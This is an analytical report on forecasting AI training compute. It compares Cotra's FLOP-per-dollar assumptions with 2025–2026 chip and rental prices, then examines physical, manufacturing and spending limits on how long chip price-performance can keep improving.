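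Del Sozzo and colleagues object that the comparison uses 16-bit numbers for the P100 and 4-bit numbers for the B200, which accounts for about a factor of four. The B200 figure also assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that doubles peak speed when at least half the numbers in a calculation are zero. Without these two factors, the gain is about 130-fold and the doubling time lengthens from 0.8 to 1.1 years. Huang's law also describes a few flagship chips and ignores price, so it is of little use as an estimate of FLOP per dollar.

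### Rental prices in 2026

Many users rent chips by the hour, and in 2026 rents rose, against the long-run trend. The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* reported in the spring that H100 rents had risen around 30% since November, because customers who could not get newer chips turned to older ones. By then, all three large makers of high-bandwidth memory had sold most of their 2026 supply. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, also contrasted rising H100 rents with the historical fall in the cost of computing.

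In mid-October, renting an H100 cost $2.74 an hour by an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). In late November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported implied rental prices of $9.52 for a B200 and $10.85 for the newer B300.

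A B200 has roughly 2.5 times the FP16 speed of an H100, but on these figures it costs 2.7 to 3.5 times as much to rent, so a renter would get less FP16 arithmetic per dollar from the newer chip. The comparison is loose, since the prices come from different measures, and a B200 also has more memory and handles 4-bit numbers. Still, it shows that better hardware does not guarantee cheaper computing while demand exceeds supply. Such shortages matter for forecasts of the next year or two but have little bearing on forecasts for 2040 unless they persist.

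### Cotra's figures for 2025

Cotra forecast 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar for 2025 in her original report and 3.8 × 10^18 in her 2022 revision. The check that follows is an original calculation, not a published estimate. It takes an H100 at Epoch AI's 2025 price of $26,000, a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s at FP16, a working life of three years (9.5 × 10^7 seconds) and Cotra's original utilisation of one third. Only the cost of the chip counts:

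10^15 × 9.5 × 10^7 × 1/3 ÷ 26,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar

The result is three times her first forecast and about a third of her second. Other reasonable assumptions move it a long way.

| Case | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|
| H100 rented at $2.74 an hour, one-third utilisation | 4.4 × 10^17 |
| H100 bought, one-third utilisation | 1.2 × 10^18 |
| H100 bought, half utilisation | 1.8 × 10^18 |
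| H100 bought, half utilisation, 8-bit numbers | 3.6 × 10^18 |
| Average chip sold in late 2025, one-third utilisation | 2.8 × 10^18 |
| Average chip sold in late 2025, half utilisation | 4.2 × 10^18 |

Cotra's revised figure fits a company that buys new chips and uses them well, while her original figure fits one that rents an H100 at 2026 prices, which also cover electricity, buildings and the cloud company's profit. Adding such costs to the purchase cases would lower the compute per dollar in all of them. Since she was estimating what a large AI company would pay, the revised figure is probably closer, though somewhat high once networking and power are included.

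The same arithmetic helps to explain why the Epoch AI estimate that Hadshar compared with the tournament forecasts was higher. By 2023 that estimate exceeded 1.5 × 10^18, the top of the superforecasters' range for 2024. At the H100's 2023 price of $30,000, one-third utilisation gives just under 1.1 × 10^18, which is inside the range, while half utilisation gives 1.6 × 10^18, which is above it. Different assumptions about utilisation could therefore produce the gap without any disagreement about the hardware. The superforecasters' miss is also less clear-cut than it looks, because a modest change in assumed utilisation determines whether they missed at all.

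### Where the forecast went wrong

If Cotra's hardware numbers were about right, something else must explain why her median of about 2050 now looks late. Scott Alexander discussed this in a 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, drawing on a report card that John Crox published in 2025. Crox compared the inputs of Tom Davidson's 2023 model with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Davidson's model was a successor to Cotra's that added the effect of AI speeding up AI research, and Alexander applied most of Crox's results to Cotra's model as well.

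Both forecasters came close on FLOP per dollar and on companies' willingness to spend. They left out the growing length of training runs, a smaller factor. Their large error was in algorithmic progress, which they expected to multiply the value of each operation by about 1.3 a year, while Epoch AI's figure was 3.0. According to Alexander, they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year overall, but it grew 10.7-fold.

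The expected total growth of 3.6-fold a year, with 1.3-fold from algorithmic progress, leaves 2.8-fold for physical computation, which actually grew 3.6-fold (matching the expected total by coincidence). On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for roughly three quarters of the gap and prices for very little. Replacing Cotra's 2.5-year doubling time with the 1.7 years of the sales-weighted series would make hardware about 1.8 times cheaper after five years. Replacing 1.3 with 3.0 for algorithms multiplies effective compute by 65 over the same period. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, its date for human-level AI moved to 2030.

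Cotra warned that algorithmic progress was the input she had spent the least time on. She relied mainly on a study of progress on ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark, and assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can optimize directly for a narrow benchmark. Alexander argues that she adjusted in the wrong direction, because later research found faster progress on hard tasks, where more improvements remain to be found, than on easy ones like ImageNet.

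The threefold figure that Crox used is also unsettled. It matches a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which covers the initial training of models from 2012 to 2023. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at models from 2023 to 2025, includes later stages of training, and estimates that the computation needed to match an existing level of ability fell 16- to 60-fold a year. Even the low end is about five times Crox's rate, and this disagreement is far wider than any that remains over the price of chips.

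## Roadmaps and limits: how long chips can keep improving

Forecasts for the 2030s and later need both a rate and an end date for the price trend. Epoch AI's 2022 study *Predicting GPU Performance* estimates the end date from the physical limits of transistors.

### Epoch AI's model of GPU limits

Epoch AI's researchers searched data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 for features that make a chip fast. They settled on the number of processor cores and the process size (the node label in nanometres). Cores alone account for 94% of the variation in FP32 speed on a logarithmic scale, and adding process size raises this to 95%.

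The model works in four steps:

1. Predict speed from the two features. In the fitted equation, doubling the number of cores raises speed by 89%, and halving the process size raises it by 32%.
2. Extend past trends. The number of cores doubled every 2.7 years, and process size halved every 4.8 years.
3. Stop the shrinking. The researchers drew a random limit, usually between 0.7 and 3 nm. They chose 0.7 nm as the hard boundary because a prototype transistor from 2020 had a part that thin, less than twice the width of a silicon atom.
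4. Stop the growth in cores. Once transistors no longer shrink, designers can add cores only by building each one from fewer transistors. The lowest number in the data was 600,000 per core, while GPUs used for large machine-learning experiments had at least four times as many. The researchers drew a second random limit, mostly between these figures.

They repeated the procedure 1,000 times for the fastest GPUs. In the median case, transistors stop shrinking in 2030 and the number of cores stops growing in 2033. Speed levels off sometime between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s in FP32. Epoch AI cites Intel's own projection of 10^15 FLOP/s around 2030.

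The result depends heavily on the assumed trends. When the researchers modelled the typical GPU instead of the fastest, the two dates moved to 2034 and 2039 and the maximum speed rose to between 3 × 10^14 and 5 × 10^15. The two forecasts conflict, because a typical GPU cannot be faster than the best one. The researchers attributed the discrepancy to the steeper trend for typical GPUs, which had been catching up with the fastest, and trusted the forecast for the fastest chips more.

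The model leaves out Tensor Cores, chips built in several layers, and alternatives such as optical computing. It accounts for heat only indirectly, and it assumes that transistors keep shrinking at their past pace until they reach the limit, even if research gets harder.

So far, FP32 speeds are compatible with the forecast. Nvidia specifies about 6.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s for the H100 and 7.5 × 10^13 for the B200, both without using Tensor Cores. AMD's MI355X, released in 2025, reaches about 1.6 × 10^14, just inside the predicted range, but it uses stacked chips, which the model excludes. The comparison is also of little use for judging AI performance. The B200 is only slightly faster than the H100 in ordinary FP32 but about 2.5 times as fast in FP16, because Nvidia has focused on improving Tensor Cores. FP32 speed could therefore level off years before AI performance does.

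### The plateau in FLOP per dollar

Epoch AI also converts the plateau into a price and arrives at 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP per dollar. That would be within a factor of 10 to 100 of Cotra's ceiling of 10^24. But the figure is what a chip computes over its whole life, before anyone divides by its price:

10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s × 9.5 × 10^7 seconds (three years) ≈ 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP

At $26,000, the 2025 price of an H100, the final generation would offer about 4 × 10^17 to 4 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, even at full utilisation. An H100's Tensor Cores are about 15 times as fast in FP16 as its ordinary cores are in FP32. If the final generation kept that ratio, it would offer at most 6 × 10^19 FLOP per dollar in FP16, which is still less than one ten-thousandth of Cotra's ceiling.

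Like Cotra, Epoch AI expects buyers to keep chips longer once progress slows. A working life of twelve years would add a factor of four, and competition could push prices closer to the cost of manufacture. Neither comes close to closing the gap. If Epoch AI's limits are roughly right, most of the second half of Cotra's curve would require a different kind of hardware.

### Where the roadmap stops shrinking

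Epoch AI used process size because data on it were available and it had closely tracked the smallest dimension of transistors. Extending that relationship to 0.7 nm is risky. IRDS's *Lithography* (2020), a chapter of the chip industry's public roadmap, lists process-size labels beside the physical dimensions that chipmakers would have to produce.

| Year | Label (nm) | Half-pitch of the finest wires (nm) | Gate length (nm) |
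|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | "5" | 15 | 18 |
| 2022 | "3" | 12 | 16 |
| 2025 | "2.1" | 10 | 14 |
| 2028 | "1.5" | 8 | 12 |
| 2031 | "1.0 equivalent" | 8 | 12 |
| 2034 | "0.7 equivalent" | 8 | 12 |

The roadmap's label reaches Epoch AI's hard boundary in 2034, but the gate is still 12 nm long. The dimensions stop shrinking in 2028 because, according to IEEE's *More Moore* chapter, a gate much shorter than 12 nm controls the current poorly, and neighbouring gates need about 14 nm between them for an electrical contact. These practical limits apply before the size of an atom does. The roadmap and Epoch AI's model give similar dates, but this is weak confirmation because they use different methods, one of which relies on a label.

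The *More Moore* chapter forecast that the shrinking would "saturate around 2028", and Epoch AI quotes the same sentence from the 2022 edition. By 2025 the roadmap had moved that date, putting the 8 nm half-pitch in 2033 instead of 2028, followed by 7 nm in 2034.

Other sources fit the later date. Semiconductor Engineering's *Key Technologies To Extend EUV To 14 Angstroms* gives a half-pitch of 11 nm (a pitch of 22 nm) for the "2 nm" generation and a half-pitch of 9 nm for the "10 angstrom" generation. The Belgian research centre imec expects the "10 angstrom" generation around 2030 or 2031, according to Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*. The industry would then reach 9 nm two or three years after the date for which the 2020 roadmap projected 8 nm. Current "3 nm" chips already have a pitch of about 23 nm, so the finest wires hardly shrink in the step to "2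 nm".

### Stalled, or shrinking by other means?

The delay could mean that chipmakers are running out of room to shrink transistors. By late 2025 the densest chips had only about 35% more transistors per square millimetre than Apple's M1, a "5 nm" processor from 2020. At the historical rate of a doubling every 2.5 years, density would have quadrupled. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the M1 was ahead of the trend and the first "2 nm" products had not yet appeared, but timing is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

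On-chip memory has improved more slowly. Processors keep the data they need most often in SRAM, a fast memory that takes up much of the chip. SemiWiki, an industry website, says that SRAM cells have "virtually stopped" shrinking in the most advanced manufacturing processes. TSMC and Intel both promise about 38 megabits of SRAM per square millimetre in their newest generations, an improvement of less than 20% after a long gap. If the arithmetic circuits shrink and the memory does not, memory takes up a growing share of the chip's area and cost.

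The delay could also mean that finer wires have become less urgent. Designers can save space by arranging circuits more tightly or by moving the power wires to the back of the chip. IRDS's *Lithography & Patterning* (2023) projects that the area per device will shrink faster than the smallest dimensions. It also suggests that manufacturers may join several small chips in one package, partly because the next generation of printing machines can expose only half the usual area at once. IRDS (2024) opens with a two-part tutorial on such packaging and its use in AI.

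Chipmakers have worked around a late technology before. ITRS's *Lithography* (2015) explains that every printing method has a "cliff", a line width below which it no longer works. For the older ultraviolet machines, the theoretical limit was a half-pitch of about 36 nm. Their replacement, extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, had been on the industry's roadmaps since 2001 but had only recently entered mass production when the 2020 edition came out. In the meantime, manufacturers kept increasing density by exposing each layer several times to print finer lines, although this was expensive.

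Because of these workarounds, the half-pitch is a poor guide to when progress will end. The evidence of a slowdown still holds, though, because the 35% gain in density already includes whatever savings designers had found by 2025. In addition, a chipmaker can move the power wires only once.

### Building upwards

The *More Moore* chapter projects that chips will have no room left to shrink in two dimensions after 2031, so designers will have to stack circuits. Epoch AI cites a 2021 estimate by the pseudonymous writer Veedrac that transistor density could still rise 20- to 100-fold. A 20-fold rise needs no stacking. Nvidia's 2020 GPUs had about 5 × 10^7 transistors per square millimetre, and the dimensions projected for 2028 imply about 10^9. The 100-fold estimate assumes that manufacturers can stack layers of logic without losing much space to wiring and power.

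Progress since 2021 has been mixed. Improvements to flat chips are arriving later than projected, and stacking logic on the scale the estimate needs remains speculative. Connections between chips have improved quickly, and makers of high-bandwidth memory have built taller stacks. But several new kinds of memory that looked promising in 2021 now look less so, and the density of ordinary DRAM, the main memory of most computers, still doubles only about once a decade. Manufacturers now plan to build DRAM cells in three dimensions, which could make density grow faster.

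For logic, the next step is to stack the two kinds of transistor in a circuit on top of each other instead of placing them side by side. The *More Moore* chapter listed this as possible in 2028, SemiWiki expected it around 2029, and imec's 2026 roadmap puts it in 2033. SemiWiki expects it to cut the size of an SRAM cell nearly in half. The gain for logic looks smaller, since in imec's plan the height of a standard circuit cell falls from 98 to about 80 nm and the spacing between gates stays at 42 nm. That fits about 22% more cells into the same area after two to three years, a pace that would double density only every seven to ten years.

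Stacking also makes manufacturing faults more likely, because each added layer can introduce one. The 2023 lithography chapter estimates that the defect rate per printed layer would have to fall about tenfold with each generation, which is many times faster than it is falling now.

Heat may be the harder limit. The *More Moore* chapter projected that the energy per switching operation would fall by only 11% per generation, or 44% over the five steps from 2020 to 2034. If heat per square millimetre stays constant, switching operations per second could therefore rise only about 1.8-fold, however many transistors the chip holds. AI chips have so far done much better than such figures suggest, because better cooling lets them use more power and because they have moved to shorter number formats, which have little room left to shrink.

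### If spending stops growing

Continued improvement depends on money as well as physical limits, since chipmakers have to pay for each new generation. In 2021 TSMC planned to spend $100 billion over three years, enough for five plants at $20 billion each. If factory costs keep doubling about every four years, as one of Barnett's commenters estimated, the same budget would pay for just over one plant in 2029, and each plant would be a much larger financial risk.

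Those bets are easy to finance as long as AI companies keep buying more chips. But *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding cannot keep growing at the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Otherwise, repeating this decade's growth in training compute would take until about 2050.

Training compute has been growing about 3.55-fold a year, a rate that would multiply it by 2,000 between 2022 and 2028. By then the largest training system might cost $140 billion and run at 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s, enough for a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about four months at one-third utilisation. If spending then stays flat, compute would grow only as fast as price-performance, an estimated 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, another 2,000-fold increase would take 22 to 23 years.

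The date is sensitive to the doubling time:

| Doubling time of price-performance (years) | Next 2,000-fold increase complete |
|---|---|
| 1.7 | 2047 |
| 2.1 (1.4-fold a year) | 2051 |
| 2.5 | 2055 |
| 3.5 | 2066 |

Two adjustments bring the date forward. Chip designers might accept lower profits in a weaker market, which could cut the cost of a data centre by about 25% to 60%, depending on the estimate. That would be a one-time gain equal to between one and three years of progress. Spending would also probably grow somewhat. If it grew by 10% a year, compute would grow 1.54-fold a year and the second 2,000-fold increase would be complete around 2046.

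The most serious objection is that price-performance might improve much more slowly than 1.4-fold a year, or nearly stop improving, if chip sales stopped growing. Chip companies pay for research out of sales, so research budgets would stop growing too, and past improvements have required ever more research. Defenders of the 1.4-fold figure reply that new chip technology takes many years to reach production, so research funded during the boom years would still be producing improvements in the 2030s. They also expect phones and other products to continue funding some of the work. They add that price-performance kept improving in the past even though nobody could ever say in advance what would keep Moore's law going.

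The delay in the first reply is real, but it only postpones the problem. Research done in the 2020s could support prices through much of the 2030s but would do little for the 2040s. The historical trend is also a less reliable guide because it comes from a period when the industry's research spending was rising. If a forecaster assumes flat spending, 1.4-fold a year is therefore optimistic for the later decades.

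### Counting the supply of chips

An alternative is to leave dollars out and count the chips that the industry can make:

training compute = FLOP/s per mm² of chip × mm² of AI chips produced × share used in the training run × training time

For the late 2020s, reasonable growth rates are 1.35-fold a year for chip speed per unit area, 1.65-fold for chip production and 1.5-fold for the share that goes into the largest training run. Multiplied together, they give about 3.3-fold a year, close to the 3.55-fold in the spending-based calculation. Most of the gain in speed per area comes from denser transistors, at about 1.25-fold a year, and the rest from better chip design.

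This method makes some of the temporary gains easier to see. A single training run cannot use more than all of the world's AI chips, so the 1.5-fold growth in its share has to end. Production can grow quickly for now because, as of 2025, AI chips accounted for only 5–10% of TSMC's leading-edge output and could take over capacity used for phone and computer chips. While that capacity lasts, the shortages are in packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Once AI chips fill the existing factories, production can grow only as fast as companies build new ones.

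If production then grows 1.3-fold a year and speed per area 1.2-fold, compute grows 1.56-fold a year, almost the same as the 1.54-fold growth calculated from slowly rising budgets and cheaper chips. The agreement is reassuring, but the calculations aren't independent, because both rely on rough guesses about the 2030s that their proponents adjusted in discussion with each other.

Electricity and construction time may slow growth earlier. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* compares how long projects of different sizes take to build. xAI's Colossus, the largest AI supercomputer at the time, drew about 300 megawatts. A system ten times larger might need over a million GPUs and more than a gigawatt. Crusoe planned to bring its campus in Abilene, Texas, to 1.2 gigawatts two years after construction began, while Meta's Hyperion, at over 1.5 gigawatts, has a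 lead time of four to five years. A significant upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years.

Lead times matter most if investors wait for results at one scale before they pay for the next. Growth can reach 3.2-fold a year if each tenfold step takes two years, but only 1.8-fold if it takes four. Companies can avoid some of the delay by ordering early or building in phases, but they risk building data centres that nobody needs.

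Supply counts are most reliable over about five years, because most of the factories and power connections that will matter in that time are already planned or under construction. A count for 2040 must instead rely on assumptions about transistor density and how many factories investors will pay for. These same two unknowns make the price forecasts uncertain.
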